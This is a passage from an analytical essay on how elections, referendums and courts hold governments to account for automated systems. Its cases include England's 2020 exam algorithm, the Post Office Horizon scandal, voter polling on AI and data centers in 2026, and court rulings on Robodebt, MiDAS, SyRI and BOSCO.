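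The party then joined a coalition with Wilders and the VVD, which voters had blamed most for the affair. Omtzigt resigned from parliament in April 2025 after a burnout. In October 2025 his party received 39,286 votes, or 0.38 per cent, and lost every seat after two years in parliament (Fondation Robert Schuman (2025), *General elections in the Netherlands*). Otjes and de Jonge note that no party with more than five seats had ever disappeared completely from the Dutch parliament. The party's only member of the European Parliament left in October 2026 because it had invited a right-wing politician to its conference (Darroch (2026), *NSC loses last seat in parliament as MEP Dirk Gotink quits party*). Days later the whole board resigned when that politician took the stage (Darroch (2026), *Two NSC MPs join exodus as Keijzer triggers conference walkout*).

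### Britain's exam grades: a reversal in four days

The exam-grading algorithm of August 2020 had a much quicker end, although the next general election was almost four years away.

The pandemic had closed schools, and the government cancelled the exams that decide who goes to university. The regulator for England, Ofqual, asked teachers to predict each pupil's grade and to rank the pupils in each subject. Because teachers tend to be generous, Ofqual then used an algorithm to keep results in line with earlier years. Leaving out some later adjustments, it set the share of a school's pupils who would get each grade as

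past share + r × (q − p),

where the past share is what the school's pupils achieved in recent years, q is the share that would be expected nationally from pupils with this year's earlier exam results, p is the same figure for the school's previous pupils, and r is the proportion of this year's pupils whose earlier results Ofqual could find.

Suppose 20 per cent of a school's history pupils usually got an A. Based on earlier exam results, 22 per cent of those past pupils were expected to get one (p), as are 26 per cent of this year's pupils (q), and Ofqual found earlier results for everyone. The school gets 20 + (26 − 22) = 24 per cent. In a class of 25 that is six pupils, so the pupil ranked seventh gets a B at best, however good her work. Teachers' predicted grades counted only in small classes, where past results were too few to be reliable, and this favoured private schools. The share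 of top grades rose by 4.7 points at private schools and by 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

The results came out on 13 August. The algorithm had lowered 39 per cent of teachers' grades, about 280,000. Pupils demonstrated outside the education ministry, lawyers prepared challenges, and on 17 August the government announced that everyone could have the teachers' grade if it was higher. The same had already happened in Scotland, which used its own system, published results on 4 August and backed down on 11 August.

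Three of the five conditions explain most of the difference from the Dutch case. Everybody affected learned of the harm on the same morning and could check their grades against what their teachers had told them to expect. They could also find each other easily, since their classmates were in the same position. The harm was easy to trace to the government, because the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had told Ofqual to prevent grades from rising. It also mattered a great deal to the pupils, because university places depended on the grades and would be gone within weeks. The victims came from every kind of family, including many that voted for the government, whereas the Dutch parents were few, often poor and often from minorities. The fourth condition hardly mattered, since pupils needed only the grades their teachers had already written down, not another party to vote for.

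The government gave way even though the fifth condition was not met. MPs worry about thousands of furious parents even when no election is near, which supports Arnold's view that politicians respond to opinions voters might act on later. Retreating also cost the Treasury nothing directly, though universities had to find room for extra students and grades became harder to compare. Giving up Robodebt, by contrast, meant giving up planned savings. The government also moved quickly partly because a court case threatened to overtake the whole admissions round.

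Scotland's election nine months later was a small test of whether voters still held the grades against their government, and the governing Scottish National Party gained a seat. By then the government had corrected the grades and the pandemic dominated politics there too, so the quick correction seems to have removed most of the penalty. In England, officials fared worse than politicians. The heads of Ofqual and the education ministry had both lost their posts by the end of August, while Williamson stayed until September 2021. Boris Johnson, the prime minister, told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had almost derailed their results.

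### The Post Office: six elections and a television drama

Horizon is accounting software that the state-owned Post Office introduced in its branches from 1999. The company that became Fujitsu's British arm built it. Horizon calculated how much cash a branch should hold, but made no decisions about people. If the cash fell short, the contract made the self-employed sub-postmaster who ran the branch responsible for the difference.

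Sometimes the calculation was wrong. In 2015 a sub-postmaster in the Scottish village of Dalmellington tried to record a transfer of £8,000 to a smaller branch. The screen froze and she pressed "enter" several times. Horizon recorded the transfer four times, as £32,000, and the accounts showed a false shortage of £24,000. Other sub-postmasters paid such sums from their savings or were prosecuted for theft or false accounting. Between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 people, about 700 of them in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

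Six general elections passed between the introduction of Horizon and the end of 2023, and the victims had no realistic chance of using any of them to hold the government to account. For years the Post Office told callers that nobody else had reported the problem, so the first condition failed even for people who were being ruined. The second failed because ministers treated the Post Office as a business that ran its own affairs. The fourth could not be met because every party that might have replaced the government had overseen part of the scandal. Labour governed until 2010, the Conservatives and Liberal Democrats together until 2015, and the Conservatives alone after that.

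The facts were still available. The magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven sub-postmasters in 2009, and the BBC broadcast an investigation in 2015. In 2019 the High Court found that Horizon had contained serious faults, and in 2021 the Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in a single ruling. By the end of 2023 fewer than a hundred people had cleared their names.

On 1 January 2024 the broadcaster ITV began showing *Mr Bates vs The Post Office*, a four-part drama about the campaign led by Alan Bates, a former sub-postmaster. Millions of people watched it. On 10 January the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that parliament would overturn the convictions by law, and the act for England, Wales and Northern Ireland took effect on 24 May.

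A careful reader could already have known most of what the drama showed. But after it aired, many more people knew, and they could assume that everyone else knew too, much as people in Brazilian towns with a radio station could in 2004. The drama also reduced a long story about the Horizon accounting software to one about a few decent people and an institution that lied to them, so viewers could take a side without understanding the software.

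The drama alone would probably not have produced a law so fast. The courts had already settled the facts, so ministers could not dispute them as Australian ministers had disputed accounts of their own scandal in 2017. In December, before the broadcast, a government advisory board had recommended overturning the convictions together, so Sunak had a proposal ready to adopt. Every party wanted to be seen to act, and an election was due within a year. We can't know how much each factor contributed, but if the drama had been shown in 2012, before the court rulings, the Post Office would still have been insisting that its software was sound.

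In the July 2024 election, little of this anger turned into votes against particular politicians. The Conservatives lost heavily, but they had been far behind in the polls well before the broadcast, after fourteen years in power and a long squeeze on living standards. Ed Davey, the minister responsible for postal affairs from 2010 to 2012, faced calls to resign in January but led the Liberal Democrats to 72 seats, the most in the party's history.

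Punishing individuals takes even longer. A public inquiry led by the retired judge Wyn Williams published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. It described the harm and the failings of the compensation schemes, and found that at least 13 people may have taken their own lives because of the scandal. At the start of 2026, the inquiry had still not published its findings on who was responsible, and the police had said they would wait for those findings before asking prosecutors to decide on charges.

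## How to tell whether AI has become a voting issue, and what a separate vote changes

Voters might punish a scandal with "AI" in the headline more harshly than they punished Robodebt or the Dutch childcare affair, because many people now worry about AI itself. The American elections of November 2026 are a good test, since much of the campaign was about data centers, the warehouses of computers that run AI and other online services. But polls that year found that AI or data centers mattered to anywhere from 1 per cent of voters to more than half, mostly because pollsters asked different questions.

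### What the poll questions measure

People can easily tell a pollster that they are concerned about something, so questions about concern can show that it is growing, but not what would make anyone vote differently. In March 2026, 66 per cent of registered voters told Fox News that they were extremely or very concerned about AI, up from 56 per cent in 2023. Fox published figures for 13 worries, and at least 62 per cent of voters were that concerned about each. Inflation came first with 86 per cent and health care second with 81, while AI tied for tenth with the prospect of an Iranian nuclear bomb.

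Rankings are more informative, though they are easy to quote selectively. Early in 2026, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance but had risen more than any other over the past year, according to Blue Rose Research's *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis*. An issue can rise quickly and still be minor. If the share of voters who put an issue first goes from one in 200 to one in 50, it has quadrupled but is still tiny.

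The economy is a useful yardstick because it clearly affects votes. In October, 84 per cent of registered voters called it very important to their vote (Hartig, 2026, *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters*), and about 40 per cent of voters named it the most important issue facing the country (PBS News, 2026, *AP Voter Poll*). The share is therefore about half as large when people have to pick one issue. For data centers, the drop is much larger. More than half of voters called them a major factor in exit polls, but only 3 per cent had named them the country's most important issue in an October NBC poll, which Reason discusses.

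In Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026), 62 per cent of 1,012 likely voters opposed an AI data center in their community, but only 1 per cent chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country, and another 3 per cent put it second. The same people answered both questions on the same days, so a change of mood or a different sample can't explain the gap.

A list of issues can also distort the answers by leaving out an issue or reminding people of one. For AP-NORC's *2026* (2025), 1,146 adults could name up to five priorities for the government in their own words. About seven in ten mentioned an economic issue, 44 per cent immigration and 41 per cent health care. AI does not appear in the published summary.

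After the election, Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent, an even lower figure than NBC's (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*).

| Question | Poll in 2026 | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Does AI concern you? | Fox News, March | 66% extremely or very concerned |
| Would you oppose an AI data center in your community? | Echelon Insights, June | 62% |
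| What is the biggest issue facing the country? | Echelon Insights, June | 1% said AI |
| What is the most important issue facing the country? | NBC, October | 3% said data centers |
| Were data centers a factor in your vote? | Exit polls, November | More than half said a major one |
| What drove your vote? | Cygnal, November | 1% said AI |

An issue that scores low on a forced choice can still hurt politicians. Gun rights also got 1 per cent in the Echelon survey, yet American politicians do not treat gun owners as safe to ignore. List and Sturm's study of governors showed that a small group can matter if its members vote on the issue.

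The method used for Robodebt, s × g × d, shows why the two kinds of poll need not conflict. Suppose data centers are a factor for 50 per cent of voters, 45 per cent of those would otherwise back the governing party, and 2 per cent of that group switch. The party loses 0.45 points. Now suppose only the 3 per cent who call data centers the top issue react, 30 per cent of them would otherwise back the governing party, and half of that group switch. The loss is again 0.45 points. The polls in the table measure versions of s, but the loss depends just as much on d, the share who switch.

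Pollsters could estimate d more accurately by asking people which candidate they prefer, and then whether they would still prefer that candidate if he promised to keep a particular system and his opponent promised to scrap it. People would probably overstate their willingness to switch, but the question would at least make them weigh the issue against everything else.

### The November 2026 midterms

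Large majorities of voters, nationally and in the states with the closest Senate races, opposed having a data center in their community, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). When Buchanan's firm asked voters which industries Democrats should crack down on, they placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies.

The wording of the questions explains part of the gap between "more than half" and 1 per cent, since a voter can have several major factors but only one main reason. The 1 per cent is also probably too low, because the categories overlap. Christian Britschgi argues in Reason that people object to data centers mainly because the centers may raise electricity prices, and a voter who blames a new data center for her power bill may well tell a pollster that she voted on the cost of living.

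Bundling, where one vote covers many issues, explains much of the rest. Most opponents of data centers voted for Democrats, but CBS News found that most self-described Republicans also opposed a local data center and still voted mainly for Republican candidates.

The claim that AI decided seats rests largely on Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026). The magazine had rated every member of Congress on a scale from AI sceptic to AI booster, and 13 of the 15 House Republicans known to have lost by the next day were boosters. That figure means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats. On support for data centers, the average Republican scored 3.64 out of 5 and the average Democrat 1.97, so in a bad year for Republicans many losers were bound to be friendly to data centers. Economic issues also hurt the president's party, according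 to CBS News (2026). A fair test would compare boosters and sceptics in equally marginal districts.

South Carolina's Senate race shows how hard it is to separate AI from other issues. Annie Andrews, a Democrat, won the seat after running ads that called the Republican incumbent "Data Center Darline". The ads used the data center to make a vivid argument about prices, accusing the senator of caring more about the president's data center than about voters' living expenses.

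According to Reason, however, Democrats who emphasized data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who did not. Britschgi suggests that nearly every candidate had turned against data centers, so the issue did little to set Democrats apart. Candidates in difficult races may also have been more willing to take a risk on a new theme.

If Britschgi is right, the issue changed policy partly by ceasing to divide the candidates. Mills reports that Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, both became more sceptical of data centers as the election approached. Abbott lost and Shapiro won. According to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026), the Democrats who won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia all took a hard line on data centers. ABC News' *Data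 centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that campaigns ran hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of television advertising featuring data centers, and that many winners promised to clamp down on them.

Leading the Future, a network backed by Silicon Valley investors, announced about $100 million for candidates friendly to the AI industry. But such groups struggled to turn their spending into victories, according to Chow (2026) in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*.

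It is therefore easier to show that data centers changed what candidates promised than that they changed who won. Arnold's account of Congress predicts this, since a politician who sees that 62 per cent of voters oppose something will respond before an exit poll can show whether it affected their votes.

### When the data center had its own line on the ballot

On the same day, voters in some towns and counties could vote directly on data centers. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports that the side favoring limits won 40 of 41 local contests. Voters approved 27 restrictions or statements of opposition, including five complete bans and twelve partial ones, and rejected 13 measures that would have helped or endorsed development. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a review requirement that also covered other kinds of development.

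An invented town of 100 voters, 60 Republicans and 40 Democrats, shows how the two results fit together. In it, 36 of the Republicans and 34 of the Democrats oppose a data center. If everyone votes for their own party's candidate, a Republican who supports the data center wins by 60 to 40. On the same ballot, a ban passes by 70 to 30, and no voter has been inconsistent. In the webinar Mills reports on, Stanford law professor Nathaniel Persily said there was little difference between how Democrats and Republicans voted in places that restricted data centers.

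The score of 40 to 1 still exaggerates how lopsided a national vote would be. As of September, citizens' petitions had put 31 of that year's 38 measures on the ballot, according to Byrne (2026), in *Ohio leads states in number of local ballot measures on data centers*. People collect signatures where they are angry and think they can win, so towns that are happy with their data centers don't hold votes. By 13 November, voters had decided 47 measures that year and opponents of development had won 46, with four more measures due in December, according to McCauley (2026), in *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*.

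A separate vote may also settle less than voters think. Nine of the 38 measures in Byrne's count were only advisory. In Clarksville, Arkansas, 425 signatures were enough to force a vote, scheduled for 1 December, on an ordinance authorising up to $50 billion in bonds for a data center. The vote concerned the financing, so rejecting the ordinance would not forbid the project.

### Whether anyone was voting on government use of AI

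Data centers are about the easiest part of AI for voters to oppose. Anyone can see the building, the neighbours all have the same complaint at the same time, and a local council has usually approved it in public. Most data centers also belong to private companies. A program that ranks applications for home care has none of these features, so votes on data centers are poor evidence of how people would vote on such a program.

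Most of the objections also concern the physical effects of data centers. In Echelon's survey, 78 per cent of voters thought data centers strain the local power grid, 74 per cent that they use too much water and 60 per cent that they lower property values. Opposition was 62 per cent for a data center that powers AI and 53 per cent for one that powers searches and video, so most of the opposition does not depend on the link to AI. Some people in Buchanan's focus groups wondered whether data centers would expand surveillance, which is a little closer to a worry about government.

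Pollsters asked little about government use of AI. Echelon asked people whether they use AI, whether they trust it, whether it will help or harm, and whether children should be barred from it, but not about how public agencies use it. Blue Rose found that 79 per cent of people worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from AI, which is a complaint about government doing too little.

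The clearest question on government use was in the Fox poll, where 93 per cent of voters wanted a human to make the final decision before a military strike that could kill people. At least nine in ten Democrats, Republicans and independents each agreed, so the issue gives voters no reason to prefer one party unless a candidate takes the other side. But Republicans were more comfortable than Democrats with autonomous weapons in general, by 52 per cent to 27 per cent.

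None of this shows that software in welfare offices, courts or police departments moved votes in 2026, but it doesn't rule that out either, since pollsters barely asked. Such software would have been harder to campaign on than data centers, which voters can see, because candidates would first have had to explain it.

### Electing the regulator

Electing an official separately is another way to unbundle issues. Besley and Coate (2003) explain why appointed regulators may please the industry. When voters elect the regulator, they choose mainly on the candidates' views on regulation, so both parties have reason to nominate someone who sides with consumers. Besley and Coate found that households paid less for electricity in American states that elected their utility regulators. It is hard to be sure that the elections caused the lower prices, because these states may differ in other ways and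 few states switch between appointing and electing regulators.

In November 2025, for example, Georgia voters elected two Democrats to the commission that sets electricity rates, each with more than 60 per cent of the vote, a year after Donald Trump had carried the state. The campaign was mostly about power bills, which data centers were expected to push up. Few other offices were on the ballot, so turnout was low and voters angry about their bills had more influence on the result.

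An elected commissioner for government software would face different incentives from an elected electricity regulator. Almost every voter pays an electricity bill, so a regulator who protects consumers pleases the majority. But most voters will never be told to repay benefits, and many want the government to catch cheats, so a commissioner seeking re-election might do best by promising more fraud detection.

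Elections are meant to make officials answer to voters, but this can harm people who are few and unpopular, such as criminal defendants. *Accountability and Coercion* (Huber and Gordon 2004) found that elected judges in Pennsylvania, who were answering to voters, gave harsher sentences as their next election approached.

### The threat of a referendum

The possibility of a referendum can change a policy even if no vote is held. *Popular Referendum and Electoral Accountability* (Le Bihan, 2018) examines how politicians behave when voters can call a referendum on their decisions. Politicians have more reason to follow voters' wishes on issues where voters could overturn a decision. This can also affect other issues, because voters who can correct one decision directly can use the general election to judge politicians on the rest.

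Some invented numbers illustrate the direct effect. An agency expects to save $10 million from a new system, and would lose $4 million if it had to switch the system off after a referendum. If q is the chance that opponents force a vote and win it, going ahead is worth

10 × (1 − q) − 4 × q

million dollars, which is negative only if q is above about 71 per cent. If a defeat would also embarrass the agency's minister enough to count as another $10 million, the threshold falls to about 42 per cent.

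In March 2026, the city council of Mason, Michigan, voted 4 to 2 to repeal the city's rules for data centers rather than put them to a referendum, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026* (2026). Residents had handed in 700 signatures for a referendum on the rules, which they thought too weak.

The threat is only as strong as the chance of winning, so it helps people most when the majority supports them. It also requires collecting signatures, which is easier for 700 neighbours than for benefit claimants who do not know of one another. Prato and Strulovici's warning about careless politicians applies here too.

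### Two Californian votes on government systems

California has held a statewide vote on a government algorithm. In 2018 the legislature passed a law to abolish cash bail, the money people pay to leave jail while awaiting trial. A risk assessment would replace it, estimating how likely each person was to miss court or commit another crime. People with low scores would normally go free, people with high scores would stay in jail until a hearing, and local rules would decide about those in between.

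The bail companies, which the law would have put out of business, paid to collect signatures for a referendum. That suspended the law until November 2020, when voters decided on it as Proposition 25. About 56 per cent rejected it, although a Democratic legislature had passed it and Joe Biden won more than 63 per cent of the state's vote on the same ballot. When the issue had its own vote, many people did not follow their party, as the theory predicts.

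Voters' views of the algorithm are much less clear. Some opponents wanted to keep cash bail. Others, including Human Rights Watch and the California branch of the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, disliked cash bail but feared that the algorithm's scores would discriminate against poor people and minorities. Both groups had to vote no. The ballot offered no way to abolish cash bail without adopting the risk assessments, so even a vote on a single law combined two issues.

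The result did not remove the software either, because many Californian counties already used risk assessments alongside cash bail and were free to continue. People who voted no because they distrusted the algorithm may have ended up with both the algorithm and the bail companies.

San Francisco voted the other way on police technology. The city had required its elected board of supervisors to approve surveillance tools before the police could use them. In March 2024 Mayor London Breed put Proposition E on the ballot, and about 54 per cent of voters approved it. It allowed the police to try a new surveillance technology for a year before seeking approval, and made it easier to use drones and cameras. The measure also loosened the rules on car chases and cut the paperwork officers had to complete after using force.

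Eight months later San Francisco's voters removed Breed. The separate vote had let them accept her policy on police technology and then judge her on everything else, and this unbundling worked in favour of the technology. Proposition E is also a warning to campaigners who assume that the public would restrain government surveillance if given the chance. Many people in the city were worried about crime and voted for tools they thought would help.

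### What a separate vote costs

Campaign money can count for more in a separate vote than in a general election, because few voters have a party to guide them on a technical question. In 2020 companies such as Uber, Lyft and DoorDash spent around $200 million on Proposition 22, which kept their drivers from becoming employees, and won with almost 59 per cent of the vote. By contrast, the data center ban that voters in Monterey Park, California, passed in June 2026 had no formal opposition, according to Governing. The developer had withdrawn in March and said it would stay out of the campaign. A supplier defending a large government contract might spend far more.

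The wording of a ballot measure also matters. Proposition 25's ballot title described a system "based on public safety and flight risk" and did not mention algorithms. Voters also had to work out that "yes" meant keeping the new law, even though its opponents had called the referendum. A measure on a fraud model would have to explain what the model predicts, what happens to people with high scores and who checks the scores. Few voters would read that much, so whoever wrote the summary would have considerable influence over the result.

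A vote is also hard to revise. Amy Wong, who campaigned for the ban in Monterey Park, was glad that future councils could not overturn it, even if developers funded friendly candidates. But the council also has to go back to the voters to correct any mistakes in it. This may not matter much for a ban on a type of building, but agencies change their software often, sometimes several times a year, and a rule that voters approved for one version may not suit the next.

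A separate vote does the most harm when the majority likes the system. If Australia had held a referendum in 2016 on checking welfare recipients' incomes against tax records, it might well have passed, since many newspapers were calling people with welfare debts cheats and few voters knew how the system averaged incomes. Ministers could then have answered every complaint by pointing to the result. The averaging would still have been unlawful, but people with debts would have found it harder to get anyone to examine it.

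## When courts stop a system, and what they leave undone

A judge can examine a system that most voters like or have never heard of. Deanna Amato, a Melbourne woman with a single Robodebt, could challenge it without the support of a majority, a newspaper or an opposition party, because the question for the judge was whether the law allowed the government to demand the money. She was one of about 433,000 people with such debts, too few to threaten a government at the polls, but the reasoning that made her debt invalid also applied to theirs.

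To sue, a claimant needs standing, which means a personal stake in the dispute or a law that lets an organisation sue on behalf of others. Somebody has to pay the lawyers and, in many countries, the other side's costs if the case fails. The claimant also needs enough information to show what the system did. And the government must have broken a law, because a judge cannot strike down a program merely for being cruel or badly designed.

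### Tribunal rulings that almost nobody saw

People could dispute a Robodebt for free at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which could review and replace officials' decisions. By the end of May 2017, according to Murphy, its members had rejected income averaging in about 29 cases, but the scheme ran for another two and a half years. The law professor Terry Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*, puts the eventual number of such decisions at around 210. The government did not appeal any of these decisions.

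The department had good reason not to appeal when it lost at the tribunal's first level. Hearings there were private, the person with the debt was the only party present and nobody published the decisions, as the judge Emilios Kyrou explained in a Federal Court of Australia speech, *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration*. An appeal would have gone to a second level, where the decision would have become public and officials would have had to apply it to everyone. By not appealing, the department gave up one person's debt at a time and kept the rest. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that the royal commission found this had "shielded" the department from bad publicity. Elizabeth Bundy, who ran the department's internal reviews, admitted to the commission that she had never read a key 2017 ruling, according to The New Daily's *Official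 never read key robodebt ruling* (2023).

Few people got as far as the tribunal. They first had to go through internal reviews, and the department often put off making the formal decision they needed before they could apply. Carney calculates that only one Robodebt in 2,000 reached the tribunal. The royal commission counted 794,000 debts, which makes about 400 cases, so tribunal members ruled against the method in roughly half the cases they heard.

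### How one claimant kept her case alive

Madeleine Masterton received her debt letter in 2018 and took the government to the Federal Court with the help of Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service that also represented Amato. On 27 March 2019 the government's lawyers advised that Masterton had a good chance of winning. The government then recalculated her debt and found she owed nothing, so the judge had no dispute to decide. The minister Bill Shorten told parliament that the government had done the same on 76 other occasions, in an answer that appears in Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice*.

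Buying off claimants in this way cost the government little compared with the A$1.7 billion it expected the wider package to save. The average Robodebt was about A$2,200, so cancelling 77 of them cost around A$170,000.

Cancelling Amato's debt and returning her money did not end her case. The government had taken her tax refund to pay the debt, so she could still claim interest, though the amount was trivial. Her case also led the government to ask the Solicitor-General, its most senior legal adviser, for an opinion, and he concluded that averaging could not prove a debt. The government abandoned the method on 19 November 2019. Eight days later it consented to a court order that Amato's debt was invalid, so the judge never heard the two sides argue over the scheme.

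Carney notes that the details of how the scheme worked remained hidden even from Victoria Legal Aid's solicitors and their very experienced barrister in both Federal Court cases.

### The class action and its two settlements

The law firm Gordon Legal filed a class action on the day the government gave up averaging. In a class action, a few named people sue on behalf of a group, everyone in the group is included unless they opt out, and a judge must approve any settlement. The government therefore could not end the case by cancelling the debts of the people named.

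The main legal ground was unjust enrichment, the claim that the government had received money it had no right to. The government admitted that averaging gave it no basis for the debts, but argued that it could keep the money of people who really had been overpaid. It settled the class action for A$112 million, without admitting liability, on the first day of the trial in November 2020.

Because the government had already refunded about A$708 million, the settlement mostly compensated people for interest. About 394,000 people shared it, an average of roughly A$260 each before distribution costs. Another 202,000 got nothing because officials had calculated their final debts from payslips or bank statements, but they still lost the right to sue. Murphy thought their claims would probably have failed at trial.

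The case depended on Gordon Legal being willing to take a large risk. The firm charged nothing unless it won and promised to cover the government's costs if it lost. Murphy doubted that a commercial funder would have backed the case or that anyone could have brought it otherwise.

The claimants also alleged that ministers and senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful. Murphy saw little evidence of this in 2021, and remarked that a "stuff up" is usually a better explanation than a conspiracy. The royal commission then published thousands of documents, many of which the claimants' lawyers had never seen. In September 2024 two members of the class, Nathan Knox and David Mandell, asked for permission to appeal against the settlement so that they could sue for misfeasance in public office. To win, they would have had to prove that officials acted beyond their powers, and that the officials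 knew or recklessly ignored both this and the harm to the victims.

The government settled again before the appeal hearing, for A$548.5 million, of which A$475 million was compensation. On one day in June 2026, Beach set aside the 2021 orders, allowed the claimants to add the misfeasance claim and approved its settlement. The lawyers had planned to put the royal commission's evidence before a court, according to The New Daily's *Robodebt compensation questions* (2025). Because the case settled, no judge has decided whether any official knew that the scheme was unlawful.

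Beach thought it would have been easy to hold the government responsible for its officials, and that the main dispute would have been over what each official knew. The claim concerned the conduct of five senior officials and no ministers, although Beach criticised ministers severely. Taxpayers will fund the settlement, so no official or minister will pay personally. The Labor government that settled had not run the scheme. In *Robodebt Class Action Appeal Settlement*, Rowland announced the deal as attorney-general and blamed "the former Liberal government", so Labor could settle without taking any blame for the scheme.

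The second settlement is larger for each person but reaches fewer people. Unlike in 2021, people had to register for a payment, and about 125,000 had done so by June 2026, according to The New Daily. That is fewer than a third of the number paid the first time. People who repaid an unlawful debt can take A$1,750 without proving loss, or submit evidence and perhaps receive more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* gives mid-2028 as the expected start of the individually assessed payments, 13 years after the scheme began. Any compensation left over goes back to the government.

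### Michigan's fraud software

The US state of Michigan began using MiDAS, a system for detecting fraud in unemployment benefits, in October 2013. One of its methods, as in Robodebt, was to average income, so a man who earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter and then lost his job appeared to have earned $500 in each of the seven weeks he spent on benefits. The software then sent him a questionnaire, often to an online account he no longer checked, and if he did not answer in time it could record fraud without an official reviewing the case. The penalty was up to four times the supposed overpayment, so someone accused of wrongly receiving $1,000 could owe $5,000 before interest.

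The state later checked 22,427 fraud findings that the software had made on its own and reversed about 93 per cent of them. Counting cases with some human involvement, the state had wrongly accused around 40,000 people.

Several claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015. That August the state stopped letting the software decide cases alone, and it later agreed to review the old findings. Grant Bauserman, whose tax refund the state had taken, brought a separate class action in September 2015, arguing that the state had taken people's property without due process, meaning fair notice and a chance to respond. The state first argued that he had sued too late, and later that nobody could claim damages from it for breaking its own constitution. The Michigan Supreme Court rejected the first argument in 2019 and the second, by four votes to three, in July 2022, almost nine years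 after MiDAS began. Three months later the state agreed to pay $20 million. By then the legislature had banned fraud findings based solely on a discrepancy detected by a computer.

Elections played little part in this. Governor Rick Snyder won re-election by four points in November 2014, when MiDAS had been running for 13 months and few people outside the agency knew how often it was wrong. By the next election, in 2018, the state had admitted the errors, but Michigan limits governors to two terms, so Snyder could not stand again and Barro's formula no longer applied to him. The Republican who stood instead, Bill Schuette, was the attorney general whose office had defended the state against Bauserman. He lost after a campaign mostly about other issues, such as roads and health care. The state kept fighting the case under the Democrats who replaced Snyder and Schuette.

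### The Dutch ruling on SyRI and the law that followed

SyRI was a Dutch system that combined tax, benefit, housing, debt and other records from many government agencies to identify people who might be committing fraud. Agencies used it mainly in poor neighbourhoods. It had a legal basis from September 2014. In February 2020 the district court in The Hague found that the law behind it violated the right to private life under the European Convention on Human Rights.

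Dutch law lets organisations sue in the public interest, so the civil rights groups and trade union that brought the case did not have to find someone SyRI had wrongly flagged. That would have been difficult, since people were not automatically told they had been flagged. The state refused to reveal how the risk model worked, arguing that fraudsters could use the information. Secrecy had helped the government in the Robodebt cases, but here it counted against the state, because the judges could not check whether the model discriminated and the law offered no other safeguard to make up for this.

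The judges declared the legal basis of SyRI invalid, and the government did not appeal. Nobody received compensation, and the ruling did not cover other risk models. Rotterdam, for example, kept using its own model until 2021 to choose which welfare recipients to investigate.

Within three months of the ruling, the government sent parliament a bill on data sharing between public bodies. Critics called the bill "Super SyRI". It became law in 2024, and parts of it took effect in 2025. The comparison is only partly fair, because the act covers partnerships against organised and financial crime, among others, and adds safeguards that SyRI lacked, such as outside audits. But it lets agencies combine data about people on a large scale, so the ruling changed the conditions for such systems more than it reduced their use.

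### Facial recognition in South Wales

South Wales Police started using live facial recognition in June 2017. Cameras scanned people in public places, and software compared their faces with a list of wanted people. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the practice in court with the help of the campaign group Liberty, which represented him. The cameras had probably scanned him twice, once while he was shopping and once at a protest. He lost in the High Court but won in the Court of Appeal in August 2020, just over three years after the police started using the system.

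The judges found that the rules left individual officers too much freedom to decide whom to put on the list and where to place the cameras. The force had also failed to assess the privacy risks properly, and had never checked whether the software was less accurate for women or ethnic minorities. They rejected his argument that scanning him had been disproportionate. They declared that the force had acted unlawfully, but awarded no damages and imposed no ban.

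The force did not appeal. It wrote new rules, had the software tested and started using it again. Other forces followed, and in 2024 police in England and Wales scanned about 4.7 million faces. Bridges had won because of flaws in the force's rules and checks, which the force could fix, and voters showed little sign of wanting stricter limits.

### Access to the code in Spain

Since late 2017, software called BOSCO has decided whether households in Spain qualify for a discount on their electricity bills. It checks an application against government records and sends the electricity company a yes or no. The transparency organisation Civio found that BOSCO was rejecting some people who were entitled to the discount, and in 2018 it asked the government for the source code. The government refused, citing intellectual property and the risk of cyberattacks.

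Civio lost twice in the lower courts. In September 2025, almost eight years after BOSCO began, the Supreme Court ordered the government to hand over the code, citing the public's right of access to information. Anyone may request public information in Spain, so Civio did not need to be a rejected applicant to sue. It sued for the disclosure itself, which the lawyers for Masterton and Amato had lacked.

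The ruling lets outsiders check the software for errors, but it did not stop the software or award anyone a discount. A household wrongly turned down still has to apply again or appeal. The ruling will matter more for a program made of written rules, like BOSCO, than for a machine-learning model, whose code may reveal little about why it rejected a particular person.

### The elections that came first

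| System | First use | Main ruling | Time | Elections in between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019 | 4 years 4 months | 2 |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | July 2022 | 8 years 9 months | 2, for governor |
| SyRI | September 2014 (legal basis) | February 2020 | 5 years 5 months | 1 |
| South Wales facial recognition | June 2017 | August 2020 | 3 years 2 months | 2, the first within days |
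| BOSCO | Late 2017 | September 2025 | Almost 8 years | 3 |

Voters had at least one election before each of these rulings, and none of the systems was a major issue in any of those elections. The courts were slow too. But they had slightly more influence than the times in the table suggest, because officials in Australia and Michigan changed course within months of a serious lawsuit, before any final judgment. The link is clear in Amato's case, which led to the Solicitor-General's opinion. In Michigan, other pressures may also have played a part.

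### What Australia's reforms would catch

In 2024 Australia replaced the tribunal with the Administrative Review Tribunal, partly to stop departments from hiding rulings again. The new tribunal can publish its reasons with names removed, and a panel of senior members can give rulings that other members must consider. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers and to the Administrative Review Council, an advisory body. The agency concerned then has three months to report what it has done.

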